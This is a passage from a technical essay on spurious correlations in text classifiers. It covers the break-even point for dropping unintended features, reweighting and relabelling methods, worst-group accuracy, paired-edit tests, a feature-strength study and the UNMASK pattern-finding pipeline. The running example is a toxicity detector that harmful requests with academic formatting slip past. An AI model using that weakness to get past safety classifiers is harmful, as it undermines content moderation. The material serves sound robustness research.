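The classifier is right in the first two rows, so its accuracy is 90%. Whenever the features conflict, it follows the unintended one, which has the larger weight (2.20 versus 1.39). The intended feature never changes a decision, but it improves the probabilities. The average loss is 0.50 with the intended feature alone, 0.33 with the unintended feature alone, and 0.25 with both. Even a third feature would get a small weight, ln(51/49) = 0.04, if it were equally independent and right only 51% of the time.

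### The break-even point

Now suppose developers use the detector on new data, in which the unintended feature is right with probability q and nothing else has changed. The detector's decisions still match the unintended feature in every message, so its accuracy is q. A classifier that uses only the intended feature scores 80%, as before. Ignoring the unintended feature lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points if q is still 0.9, makes no difference at 0.8, and raises accuracy by 30 points at 0.5 and 70 points at 0.1. Using it less improves accuracy only when q is below 0.8, so a correlation that weakens from 90% to 81% is still worth using.

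In this example, penalising the unintended feature's weight changes accuracy abruptly. If the penalty lowers that weight from 2.20 to 1.50 while the intended feature's weight stays at 1.39, the probability of the label that the unintended feature points to falls from 69% to 53% when the features conflict, but no decision changes. Once the weight drops below 1.39, the classifier follows the intended feature in every conflict, and its accuracy jumps from q to 80%. Lowering the weight further doesn't change accuracy. (If training also readjusts the intended weight, the switch comes when the unintended weight is about 1.13.) With many features of different strengths, the change would be more gradual. Even then, a modest reduction in reliance may leave accuracy unchanged, and a larger one can help without eliminating reliance.

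### Conditions for a gain

Regularisation against an unintended feature improves out-of-distribution performance only if the feature's correlation with the label weakens past the break-even point or reverses. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reports experiments with artificial correlations in medical data. Methods designed to carry over to new data sources beat ordinary training by a significant margin only when the correlation was extreme in training and flipped in the test data. Even then, they did much worse than an ordinary classifier trained on data without the artificial correlation.

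The intended feature must also be learnable, and its relation to the label must still hold in the new data. Suppose both features become less reliable there, so that the intended one is right 65% of the time and the unintended one 70%. Dropping the unintended feature then loses 5 points of accuracy. An unreliable intended feature can also make a classifier rely more on unintended ones. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) describes this in a simulation of generative classifiers, which model what the examples in each class look like. As the intended feature became noisier, these classifiers used the spurious and noise features more.

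Finally, the penalty must not also remove the intended feature. The worked example keeps the two features in separate columns, but in an embedding their patterns can overlap. If a penalty lowers the intended feature's accuracy from 80% to 72%, the break-even point falls to 0.72. In an extreme case, Joshi and colleagues deleted word overlap, which sharply lowered accuracy on some sentence pairs.

### When removal lowers accuracy

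A feature can be worth keeping even if it adds no information beyond the intended features. Khani and Liang (2020), in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately*, showed this for linear models with more features than training examples. Many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly in such models, and Khani and Liang assumed that training picks the set with the smallest sum of squared weights.

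Their simplest example has two intended features, z₁ and z₂, and one unintended feature, s:

y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and s = z₁ + αz₂

The only training example has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Without s, the model puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and 0 on z₂. With s, it can fit the example with a smaller sum of squared weights by putting a weight of 1 on z₁ and 1 on s, because 1² + 1² is less than 2². Since s contains αz₂, this second model in effect puts a weight of α on z₂, whose true weight is 2. If α is between 0 and 4, it is closer to 2 than 0 is, so removing s increases the error on new data in which z₂ varies. If α is below 0 or above 4, removing s reduces that error.

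The training example contains no information about z₂, so we can't tell from it which case applies. Khani and Liang also prove that removing s can raise or lower the error, depending on the other features, even when the data are balanced so that s and the label are independent in both training and test data. Removing a feature can also make the model rely more on others. In another of their examples, deleting one of two unintended features raised the weight on the other from 2/3 to 1.

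A toxicity classifier trained on 500 labelled Wikipedia comments showed similar effects. Replacing 17 identity terms with a placeholder lowered its accuracy only slightly, from 90.1% to 89.0%, and made it more robust: when the researchers swapped in the most misleading identity term for each comment, the accuracy of the classifier that used the terms fell to 74.9%, while the other's stayed at 89.0%. Accuracy changed much more on comments containing "gay", falling by 40 points on toxic ones and rising by 19 on harmless ones. Some comments are toxic only because of the group they name, so part of the loss was unavoidable. Another part may not be a real loss, since the annotators had labelled comments such as "username is gay" as toxic.

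In Khani and Liang's experiment with pairs of handwritten digits, the task was to read the left digit, and the right digit was the same in 90% of training pairs. Removing the right digit's label from the input lowered accuracy from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs and raised it from 53.4% to 64.1% on pairs that didn't match. If those figures carried over to new data, removing the label would raise overall accuracy when fewer than about 86% of pairs matched, which is not far below the training rate.

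Removing the identity terms reduced accuracy less when there was more training data, so this objection matters most for small datasets. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the full toxicity classifier, which had access to the identity terms, to label extra comments. They then trained a second classifier, without access to those terms, on the extra comments and the original labelled data. It reached 89.6% accuracy, recovering about half of the loss.

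### Relearning an unstable feature

A feature is still informative after its correlation with the label reverses. At q = 0.1 in the worked example, a weight of −2.20 on the unintended feature would give an accuracy of 90%, ten percentage points higher than ignoring the feature. But the developers would first have to discover the reversal, which is hard because new data usually comes without labels.

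Eastwood, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier*, solve this by using the stable feature as a provisional source of labels. In the worked example, their approach would go as follows:

1. Label the new messages with the intended feature alone. These labels are right 80% of the time.
2. Measure r, the share of messages in which the unintended feature agrees with the provisional label.
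3. Correct for the errors in the provisional labels. Since r = 0.8q + 0.2(1 − q), it follows that q = (r − 0.2)/0.6. An observed agreement of 26% means that q is 0.1.
4. Set the new weight to ln(q/(1 − q)), here −2.20, and add the two features' contributions as before.

The method was tested on simulated data much like this, with a stable feature that predicted the label correctly 75% of the time. The unstable feature was correct 95% of the time in one training source and 70% in the other, but only 10% in the test data. Test accuracy was 9.9% with ordinary training, 74.9% with a method that uses only stable features, and 89.2% with the method being tested.

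Their proof assumes that the stable feature is informative, that its relation to the label does not change, and that the two features are independent given the label. Without independence, errors in the provisional labels could correlate with the unstable feature and make the correction in step 3 inaccurate. The method still scored 88.6% in a second simulation that broke this assumption, a result Eastwood and colleagues only partly explain. The greatest practical obstacle is probably obtaining a reliable stable classifier. The method also cannot help with a sensitive feature such as gender, because it would use whatever relation gender had to the label.

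### How often correlations shift enough

Whether developers should exclude irrelevant features depends heavily on how often q falls below the break-even point in real data. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) suggests that it seldom does. Nastl and Hardt studied 16 prediction tasks with tabular data on subjects such as health, income and voting, each with a natural shift between groups of people or places. In all 16, models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to causes of the outcome, on both the original and the new data. In their simulations, the restricted models were more accurate only after a strong shift, which is consistent with the break-even argument.

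Keeping only causes, as this study did, removes much more than unintended features, though. To predict diabetes, the study kept 4 of 25 features and dropped hypertension because diabetes can cause it. A doctor would surely consider hypertension relevant. The study is therefore good evidence against keeping only causes, but weaker evidence against removing an unintended feature such as a hospital's name.

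Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, respond to such findings by criticising the test data. On most popular benchmarks, models that are more accurate in distribution are also more accurate out of distribution, a pattern called "accuracy on the line". In the worked example, this pattern holds when q is above 0.8. Below 0.8, the classifier that scores better on the original data scores worse on the new data. A benchmark that shows the pattern therefore contains no shift large enough for removing the unintended feature to improve accuracy. This is a fair criticism of the benchmarks as tests of robustness, but it doesn't show how common the damaging shifts are in practice.

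Averages can hide such shifts even when they affect much of the test set. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched standard test sets for subsets in which higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower out-of-distribution accuracy. They found coherent subsets of this kind, some covering more than half of the test set. Because they searched for these subsets deliberately, the result does not show how often a classifier will encounter such data in practice.

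Training against spurious correlations can have the opposite side effect. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports on two models that answer questions about images. Fine-tuning them on more kinds of misleading example raised their accuracy on kinds they had not trained on, but lowered it on ordinary images. Whether users benefit would again depend on the mix of misleading and ordinary images they supply.

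### Why generic regularisation can miss

Most regularisation penalises all weights by the same rule. In the worked example, no such penalty can help, at any strength. If training ended with the larger weight on the intended feature, swapping the two weights would leave the penalty unchanged and lower the loss, because the unintended feature is right more often in the training data. The unintended feature therefore keeps the larger weight, and accuracy on new data stays at q until the penalty is strong enough to reduce both weights to zero.

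Penalties that favour sparse solutions can do worse. In the worked example, if the penalty is λ times the sum of the absolute weights, any λ between about 0.21 and 0.40 sets the intended weight to zero and keeps the unintended one. The best classifier with a single feature uses the formatting, so choosing a simpler classifier does not guarantee that it uses the right features or generalises better. Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that hypotheses that depend on few features carry over to new data, but their theorem requires the training and test data to overlap sufficiently on the features that matter and on those that the hypothesis uses.

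The scale of a feature also affects how much a classifier relies on it. The data model in *Let Samples Speak* multiplies the spurious feature by a constant B to represent its strength. If B is 10, a weight of 0.22 has the same effect on the score as a weight of 2.20 without the scaling, but a penalty on squared weights is a hundredth as large. The penalty therefore favours the strong feature, whether or not it is the intended one.

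Settings of the training algorithm can also help or harm for reasons unrelated to the task. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) examines a setting that changes how training treats directions in which the inputs vary a lot or a little. Lower values made a network more vulnerable to a spurious feature in low-variance directions, and higher values made it more vulnerable to one in high-variance directions, so a developer needs to know where the feature lies to choose between them. *Causal Regularization* (2019) nevertheless recommends that anyone who wants a causal model regularise more strongly than they would for predictive accuracy alone. It presents this as a starting point for discussion and acknowledges that its assumptions are oversimplified.

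### Learning rates

Generic choices do better when the intended feature is more predictive than the spurious one in training. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies the learning rate, which sets how far training moves the weights at each step. It uses image and synthetic datasets in which the intended feature always predicts the label but is harder to learn than a spurious one. In Colored MNIST, for example, the task is to recognise handwritten digits. Colour matches the digit in 97.5% of the training images, but this link does not hold in the test images.

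Higher learning rates generally gave better results, and the choice of rate mattered more for larger models. Across the rates tried, test accuracy on Colored MNIST ranged from 68.3% to 91.5% for ResNet18, a standard image network, and from 55.7% to 86.4% for the larger ResNet50. For a much simpler network, it ranged only from 72.7% to 76.1%.

Barsbey and colleagues trace the effect to confident mistakes. Early in training, a network relies on colour and misclassifies the few images in which colour and digit conflict. A large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, which makes it more confident in these mistakes. In a simplified case with two classes, suppose every score is 2 in the direction that colour indicates. The loss is 0.13 on an ordinary image and 2.13 on a conflicting one, so the 2.5% of images that conflict contribute 30% of the total loss. If the scores double to 4, the losses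 become 0.02 and 4.02, and the same images contribute 85%. Training then mostly corrects the reliance on colour. With a small learning rate, the network can keep relying on colour and memorise the conflicting images.

Ordinary weight penalties did almost as well in these experiments. On Colored MNIST, the best accuracy was 92.2% from tuning the learning rate, 90.3% from penalising absolute weights and 89.7% from penalising squared weights. Combining a high learning rate with the squared penalty gave up to 94.3%. This fits the swapping argument, which favours the intended feature when that feature is right more often. The learning-rate results imply less for a text classifier like the one in the worked example, because logistic regression has a single best solution there. The learning rate affects how fast training reaches that solution but not which feature gets the larger weight.

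Weakening a shortcut's correlation with the label by including more conflicting examples does not always help, at least in artificial tasks with an exact rule to learn. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to tell whether the sum of a sequence of integers is odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest integer is odd or even. When the shortcut was right in half of the training examples, no better than chance, no run of a two-layer model scored 100% on test data that penalised the shortcut. When it was right in 90% of them, 77% of runs did. With the same imbalance, a one-layer model kept relying on the shortcut.

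### Restricted corrections

Developers can also change what the loss rewards without specifying the unintended feature. In the worked example, the 100 messages that the ordinary classifier gets wrong are exactly those where the unintended feature is wrong. If developers count each of these messages nine times in training, the unintended feature is right 50% of the time, while the intended feature is still right 80% of the time. The best classifier then uses only the intended feature.

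In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) build on this idea. They train a model in the ordinary way on 80% of the training data and record p, the probability it gives to the correct label, for each example in the other 20%. They weight each of these examples in proportion to exp(γ(1 − p)). With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. They then find the few directions in which the embeddings of the heavily weighted examples vary most, and learn a correction to the classifier's scores that can use only those directions.

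The researchers raised worst-group accuracy on two text tasks without using group labels for training or tuning. It rose from 63.2% to 71.6% on CivilComments, a toxicity dataset with groups defined by the identities that comments mention, and from 66.4% to 69.7% on MNLI, where negation words are correlated with the "contradiction" label. Average accuracy did not fall on either task. Just Train Twice, an older method that gives more weight to an earlier model's errors, had a worst-group accuracy on CivilComments of 69.3% with group labels for tuning, but 51.0% without them, which is worse than ordinary training.

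On all five image and text datasets where the two were compared, restricting the correction worked better than retraining the whole final layer. On chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy was 75.3% with the restriction and 56.4% without it. But the restriction has to select the right directions. In a synthetic test, choosing directions by the overall variation in the data, without the error weights, brought no improvement, regardless of the number of directions allowed.

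The method also gives mislabelled examples high weights, because they look like serious errors, and its correction to the final layer cannot supply an intended feature that the embedding lacks. The training data must also include examples that the classifier gets wrong. If every harmless message in the data asked for academic formatting and no toxic one did, a classifier that relied on the formatting would make no mistakes there, and there would be no conflicting examples for a larger learning rate or a weighted correction to use.

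## Testing whether a classifier relies on a feature

Developers usually check a classifier on a held-out sample of its training data. In that sample, an unintended feature predicts the label as well as it did in training, so relying on it raises the score. The toxicity detector in the worked example gets 90% of held-out messages right by relying on academic formatting. A detector that did not use formatting but interpreted requests more accurately could also get 90%, and developers could not tell the two apart by their scores.

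McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, showed that two classifiers with the same held-out score can be very different. They trained BERT, a language model, 100 times on MNLI, changing only the random starting weights of its final classifier and the order of the examples. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out data, and any two agreed on an average of 93.1% of the examples. They then tested the models on sentence pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. A model that relies on word overlap will wrongly predict that it does. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

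### Data from another source

One alternative is to test on a naturally different dataset, as Wu and colleagues did with ToxicChat. This shows how well a classifier performs on texts that people actually write, but it is a weak test of reliance because many things change at once. Accuracy may fall because the new texts contain different vocabulary, or because their annotators defined toxicity differently.

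Good accuracy on new data is just as hard to interpret, because the data may contain no damaging shift. Salaudeen and colleagues criticise popular benchmarks for this defect. They suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change how features relate to labels. Developers can also measure the correlation between the feature and the label in a new dataset before using it. If formatting still correlates with the "harmless" label, the dataset cannot show whether a detector relies on formatting.

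Using several datasets helps only if developers look at each result separately. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that an average across datasets can hide important variation.

### Conflict sets

A conflict set consists of texts in which the feature points to the wrong label, such as harmful requests with academic formatting. HANS is a conflict set for three shortcuts in textual inference, including word overlap. It also contains sentence pairs for which each shortcut gives the right answer, which are necessary because a model that never answered "entailment" would get every conflicting pair right regardless of their content. A model that relies on a shortcut should score close to 100% where the shortcut works and close to 0% where it fails.

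A low score on the conflicting pairs can have a cause other than reliance on the feature, such as the unfamiliar grammar in HANS. Joshi and colleagues found that BERT got 12.9% of the non-entailments in HANS right, compared with 82.5% of the non-entailments with high word overlap in MNLI. The size of the failure therefore depends heavily on the design of the conflict set. A conflict set also doesn't show how often users will supply such texts.

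### Accuracy by group

Developers can look for the same failures in an ordinary test set by dividing it into groups. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as a combination of a feature value and a label, so a feature that is present or absent and two labels give four groups. *UNMASK* uses 16 groups for CivilComments, one for each combination of two labels and eight identities. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy in any group:

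worst-group accuracy = min over groups g of (correct predictions in g / texts in g)

The invented counts below show what this measure adds. Two toxicity detectors, A and B, classify the same 1,000 messages, 80 of which are toxic. A relies heavily on formatting.

| Group | Messages | A correct | B correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, no formatting request | 50 | 40 (80%) | 40 (80%) |
| Toxic, formatting request | 30 | 3 (10%) | 21 (70%) |
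| Harmless, formatting request | 320 | 318 (99%) | 304 (95%) |
| Harmless, no formatting request | 600 | 588 (98%) | 576 (96%) |
| **Average accuracy** | 1,000 | 94.9% | 94.1% |
| **Worst-group accuracy** | | 10% | 70% |
| **F1 for "toxic"** | | 62.8% | 67.4% |

A wins on average accuracy and B on the other two measures. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged messages that are toxic, with recall, the share of toxic messages that the detector flags:

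F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

TP is the number of toxic messages flagged, FP the number of harmless messages flagged, and FN the number of toxic messages missed. For A, these are 43, 14 and 37, so F1 is 86/137. For B, they are 61, 40 and 19, so F1 is 122/181.

Average accuracy is misleading here because toxic messages are rare. A detector that never flagged anything would be 92% accurate and have an F1 of 0. B catches 18 more toxic messages than A but raises 26 more false alarms. Average accuracy weights both kinds of error equally, so B scores lower, with eight fewer messages classified correctly. F1 excludes harmless messages that a detector correctly leaves unflagged, so their large number cannot raise it.

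F1 and worst-group accuracy can also rank detectors differently. If B flagged 20 more harmless messages, its F1 would drop to 60.7%, below A's, but its worst-group accuracy would stay at 70%. A developer who cares about both false alarms and failures hidden within a group should report both measures. Average accuracy also depends on the mix of messages. If 60 of the 80 toxic messages asked for formatting, and each detector kept its accuracy within every group, average accuracy would be 92.8% for A and 93.8% for B, but their worst-group accuracies would not change.

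Worst-group accuracy is often imprecise because it depends on very few texts. With 30 messages in the smallest group, one message changes the result by 3.3 percentage points, and the margin of error around B's 70% is about 16 points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) compared correction methods on image tasks where conflicting examples were scarce in the validation data too. Delzer and Bender found that this scarcity made validation scores unreliable for choosing models and settings.

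Low accuracy in one group does not prove that the feature is responsible, either. Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, propose a check. They train one model in the ordinary way and another with extra weight on small groups, which penalises use of the spurious correlation. They then compare how well the two models predict the labels in the worst group:

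K = log [P(worst-group labels | reweighted model) / P(worst-group labels | ordinary model)]

A high K means the correlation makes the task harder. K was 1.00 for CivilComments but −0.15 for MNLI, where the groups depend on negation. Reweighting did not help MNLI's worst group, so that group is probably hard for some other reason. This fits Joshi and colleagues' finding that negation is necessary for the task. It also means that the improvement Gourabathina and colleagues reported on MNLI is weaker evidence that the classifier relies less on the feature than the improvement they reported on CivilComments.

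### Paired texts

The most direct test uses pairs of texts that differ only in the feature. A tester takes a message, adds or removes the formatting request, and compares the classifier's outputs. Two measures are useful:

- **Average effect:** the mean of (score with the feature − score without it).
- **Flip rate:** the share of pairs in which the predicted label changes.

In the example from the first section, a formatting request lowered a harmful message's score from +2 to −1, an effect of −3 that also changed the label. The same request could lower another message's score from +5 to +2 without changing its label. The flip rate would include only the first case, although the classifier relies on formatting equally in both.

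Paired texts can also show why a classifier performs differently on two groups of texts. Suppose the tester removes the formatting requests from the 30 toxic messages that contain them. If detector A now catches 24 of the messages instead of 3, the requests caused most of its misses. If it catches only 5, the messages are hard to detect for another reason.

This test works only for irrelevant features, because editing a necessary one such as "not" often changes the correct label too. The edited texts must also be natural enough for the result to apply to real texts, which is a particular concern when software produces the edits in bulk. A large effect does not show that accuracy will fall, since the feature's correlation with the label may still be above the break-even point.

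### Which feature a classifier learns

Sometimes the intended and unintended features both match the label perfectly in the training data. For example, if all the code in a training set is in Spanish and all the prose is in English, a classifier can learn to recognise either the language or the code. Recent experiments on "feature strength" tested which of the two features a classifier learns in cases like this.

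The researchers trained classifiers to separate Spanish code from English prose, then tested them on Spanish prose and English code. The classifiers sorted these texts by language, even though the researchers might have wanted them to recognise code. The researchers repeated the procedure with pairs drawn from 37 features, including lying, formal style, medical topics and a planted emoji. There were 663 usable pairs. The features in each pair can be correlated in two ways (in this example, the classifiers could instead be trained to separate English code from Spanish prose), so there were 1,326 tests.

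Language models wrote most of the passages and checked that each had the right features. Both classes drew on the same pool of topics, and the researchers matched the lengths of the test passages. The main experiments used a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, for both fine-tuning and probing. Fine-tuning trained the whole model to answer "X" or "Y". Probing left the model unchanged and trained a linear classifier on its internal activations, averaged over each passage. The toxicity detector in the earlier sections is similar to a probe.

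To score a contest between features A and B, the researchers took the log-odds in favour of the label that A points to, and averaged them over the two kinds of conflicting text. Suppose a classifier gives Spanish prose log-odds of 4 towards the label for Spanish code, and English code log-odds of 2 towards the label for English prose. It follows the language both times, by an average of 3, which corresponds to odds of about 20 to 1. (These numbers are invented.) The researchers then gave every feature a strength s, choosing the values by least squares so that

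average log-odds in favour of A over B ≈ s(A) − s(B)

This works like a chess rating, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of a game. If language has a strength of 5 and code a strength of 2, language should win by 3. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences.

To test the ratings, the researchers left out one pair at a time, calculated the strengths from the remaining pairs and predicted the winner of the missing one. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probing. Language and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest features. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy were among the weakest, which is a problem for anyone training a classifier to detect them. In a larger model with 27 billion parameters, harmfulness was stronger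 relative to other features, but the overall pattern was largely the same.

There is a simple explanation for the results on probes. Suppose language moves the average activations by +a for Spanish and −a for English, and code moves them by +b when present and −b when absent. The training classes then lie at a + b and −a − b around a common centre. A strongly regularised probe points roughly along the difference between them, in the direction a + b. For Spanish prose, which lies at a − b, the probe's score is proportional to

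(a − b)·(a + b) = |a|² − |b|²

The probe therefore follows whichever feature moves the activations further. If the lengths of a and b are 3 and 2, the result is 9 − 4 = 5 in favour of language, regardless of which feature the developers intended. When the researchers put an instruction naming the intended feature before each passage, it barely affected the probes, but it usually shifted fine-tuned models towards that feature.

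A feature's measured strength holds only for the training method used. The rankings of features under probing and fine-tuning had a correlation of only 0.63, although the probe ranking was almost the same in four other models. Even within one method, a single strength score per feature sometimes isn't enough to predict which feature a model will learn. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy texts from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but when the confident texts were sad and the hedged ones happy, it learned confidence. When two features were about equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a model that learned neither and gave almost every text the same label.

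Real training data usually contains some conflicting examples, which can change the outcome. When the researchers added one of the two conflicting combinations to the training data, labelled according to the weaker, intended feature, the classifier handled the other combination correctly in 69% of cases. It failed systematically when the difference in strength between the two features was above about 12.7. The number of conflicting examples mattered more than their share of the data.

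AI systems did most of the work, and nobody reviewed the code in detail. The write-up gives about an 80% chance that the overall account is right, but states that it is more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong. The main concern it states is the generated passages. The strengths are therefore best used to decide which features to test for first.

### Fair comparisons

Even with a good test, developers can draw the wrong conclusion about which training method is better if they also use the test to choose settings. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) describes this problem in VQA-CP, a benchmark of questions about images. Its designers arranged the data so that answers common in training for a given type of question were rare in the test set. Most of the published methods exploited this arrangement, and many researchers used the test set to select their models.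 A baseline that ignored the image and favoured answers rare in training could beat the best published methods on some question types.

The same could happen with the toxicity detector. If formatting pointed to the wrong label in 90% of test messages, tuning on those messages would favour a detector that treats formatting as a sign of toxicity. That detector would score well on the test but fail wherever the original correlation held. Developers should choose settings using separate data, then run the same trained model on both in-distribution and out-of-distribution tests. In work on VQA-CP, researchers often retrained their models before measuring in-distribution accuracy, which hid the loss of accuracy.

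With too few training runs, one model can also look better than another by chance. In McCoy and colleagues' experiment, two models that differed only in random seed could score more than 60 points apart on the swapped sentences. Changing the seed only in the last stage of training may understate the variation. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) reports that pairs of models agreed on 88.3% of the conflicting HANS examples when they shared a pre-training run, but on 81.9% when they did not. Logistic regression on fixed embeddings has a single best solution, so changing its starting weights reveals little. Developers should instead retrain it on different samples of the data.

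Which method works best also depends on the benchmark. Bell and colleagues found that the best method on Waterbirds, an image benchmark, was the second worst on another, NICO++. They advise choosing a method by its results on the benchmark most similar to the task.

A method can improve accuracy for reasons unrelated to the feature it targets. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined a method that trains a model to focus on the parts of an image that people consider relevant. It raised accuracy on VQA-CP from 40.1% to 48.2%. But accuracy was almost the same when the model was trained to focus on irrelevant parts (48.0%) or random parts (48.1%). All three versions reduced accuracy on the training data, and Shrestha and colleagues concluded that the gain came from weakening what the model had learned about common answers.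 Accuracy reached 48.9% with a penalty that pushed all answer scores towards zero, applied to 1% of the data.

Developers who penalise unintended features need a control to test whether any gain in out-of-distribution accuracy comes from the choice of features. They can penalise an equal number of randomly chosen features that are active about as often, and tune the strength of that penalty just as carefully. If accuracy rises as much as it did with the original penalty, the choice of features did not cause the gain.

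Paired texts need a control feature. Adding a formatting request, for example, also makes a message longer, and the classifier may be reacting to length. To measure the effect of length, a tester can add a neutral sentence of the same length to the original messages. If the formatting request lowers the average score by 3 and the neutral sentence lowers it by 2.5, only the remaining 0.5 is evidence of reliance on formatting.

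## Finding unwanted surface patterns in text and retraining to reduce reliance

All the tests in the previous section start with a feature that somebody already suspects. *UNMASK*, which Chidaksh Ravuru and Shashank Srivastava published in August 2026, also automates the search for such features, so nobody has to label them by hand. A language model proposes surface patterns that might be spurious, and statistical tests check which of them correlate with a label. Testing a classifier on edited texts then shows whether it uses those patterns, and retraining reduces its reliance on the ones it does use. The main test case was textual inference, using BERT and RoBERTa classifiers trained on MNLI.

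### Patterns as executable rules

Ravuru and Srivastava showed GPT-4o 5,000 examples from MNLI, balanced across the three labels, in batches of 40 without the labels. For each batch, they asked for up to five patterns that a program could detect and that were not essential to the task. GPT-4o wrote a description of each pattern and one line of Python that returns true or false for any text. For example, the rule for negation checks whether the second sentence contains any of 21 words such as "no", "never" and "doesn't", and a rule for word overlap checks whether the two sentences share more than two words.

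A rule gives the same answer every time and takes almost no compute to run on a whole training set. Language models were less reliable at detecting patterns directly. The best of the three models tested agreed with the programmed answer 93.9% of the time overall, but only 84.8% when a pattern combined several conditions.

Because generated code can be wrong, a second model, Qwen3-32B, checked each rule's output against its description, and GPT-4o rewrote the faulty rules. The researchers also merged duplicates, including rules that had similar descriptions and applied to mostly the same texts. This reduced 625 candidates to 172.

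Some of the surviving rules still don't do what their names suggest. "Contradictory absolute terms" is true whenever exactly one of the two sentences contains "never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere", even if the other has no absolute term. A rule for film reviews is supposed to find "favorite" in a negative context, but it counts the letters "no" anywhere in the review as negative context, even inside "know", so in practice it matches almost any review containing "favorite". Anyone who uses such a list should read the code as well as the descriptions.

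### Odds ratios and replication

With 172 rules and three labels, there were 516 possible associations to test. Each test starts from a table of four counts. For negation and the "contradiction" label, the published rates imply roughly these counts in a sample of 1,500 sentence pairs:

| | Contradiction | Other label |
|---|---|---|
| Negation word in second sentence | 158 | 140 |
| No negation word | 342 | 860 |

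The odds of contradiction are 158 to 140, or 1.13, with a negation word and 342 to 860, or 0.40, without one. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds ratio:

odds ratio = (158/140) / (342/860) ≈ 2.8

The published value is 2.86, and the small difference comes from rounding. An odds ratio of 1 means no association. The ratio of the probabilities is smaller, since 53% of pairs with negation are contradictions, compared with 28% of pairs without it.

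An odds ratio can be high even if the pattern hardly helps to predict the label. Sharing more than two words has an odds ratio of 3.49 for entailment, higher than negation has for contradiction. But about three-quarters of all pairs share that many words, and 39% of them are entailments, compared with 33% of all pairs. The odds ratio is high because only about 16% of the remaining pairs are entailments.

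Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong as the one observed, given the row and column totals. With 516 tests and a threshold of 5%, about 26 associations would pass even if no pattern were related to any label. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank)/516, and accepts the associations up to and including that one. This limits the expected share of accepted associations that are false to 5%.

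They did this on 70% of the examples, then retested the selected patterns on the other 30%. Picking the strongest of many associations tends to overstate their strength, and retesting on a fresh sample reveals which were mostly due to chance. A pattern had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 in both samples. Both samples came from MNLI, though, so replication cannot show whether an association holds in other data.

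The final step was to score the remaining patterns by odds ratio, how many of the label's texts they covered, and how often they predicted the label correctly, then keep the top ten. These included three versions of word overlap, several of negation, and an unusually long second sentence. Researchers had known about negation since *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which traces such patterns to how crowdworkers write sentences. For example, one crowdworker who was asked to contradict a sentence about a woman selling bamboo sticks wrote that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

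The top-ranked pattern combines "always", "all" or "every" in the first sentence with "never", "none" or "no" in the second. Its odds ratio of 10.01 is based on about six of the 1,500 held-out pairs, five of them contradictions. If one of those five had a different label, the odds ratio would be about 4.

### Editing a pattern out

A correlation between a pattern and a label in the data does not show that a classifier uses the pattern. A quick screen used texts in which a pattern pointed to the wrong label, such as pairs with a negation word that were not contradictions. Negation passed if the classifier predicted "contradiction" more often on those pairs than on pairs without a negation word. All ten patterns passed for both classifiers. But pairs with negation may resemble contradictions in other ways, so the screen was only preliminary.

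The main test used paired edits. GPT-4o rewrote each text as lightly as possible to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The rule checked that the pattern was gone, and Qwen3-32B worked out the label of the new text without seeing the old one. If an edit failed, GPT-4o tried again with feedback. The researchers then measured how far the edit lowered the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern. They counted the classifier as using a pattern if the average drop was more than 3 percentage points and statistically significant at the 1% level.

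By this test, BERT used nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa used six, and the results were the same in three training runs. Removing word overlap lowered the probability of entailment by 11 to 15 points, and removing negation lowered the probability of contradiction by 8 points. Three patterns that combine negation or absolute words with other words affected only BERT. Both classifiers received the same edited texts, so poor edits are unlikely to explain this difference.

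Poor edits could still have distorted the size of the effects. A person checked 50 of the accepted inference edits and found that five had weakened the relation between the sentences, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". If a tenth of all edits did this and each lowered BERT's probability for the old label by 50 percentage points, those edits alone would produce an average drop of 5 points, even though lowering the probability would be correct in those cases.

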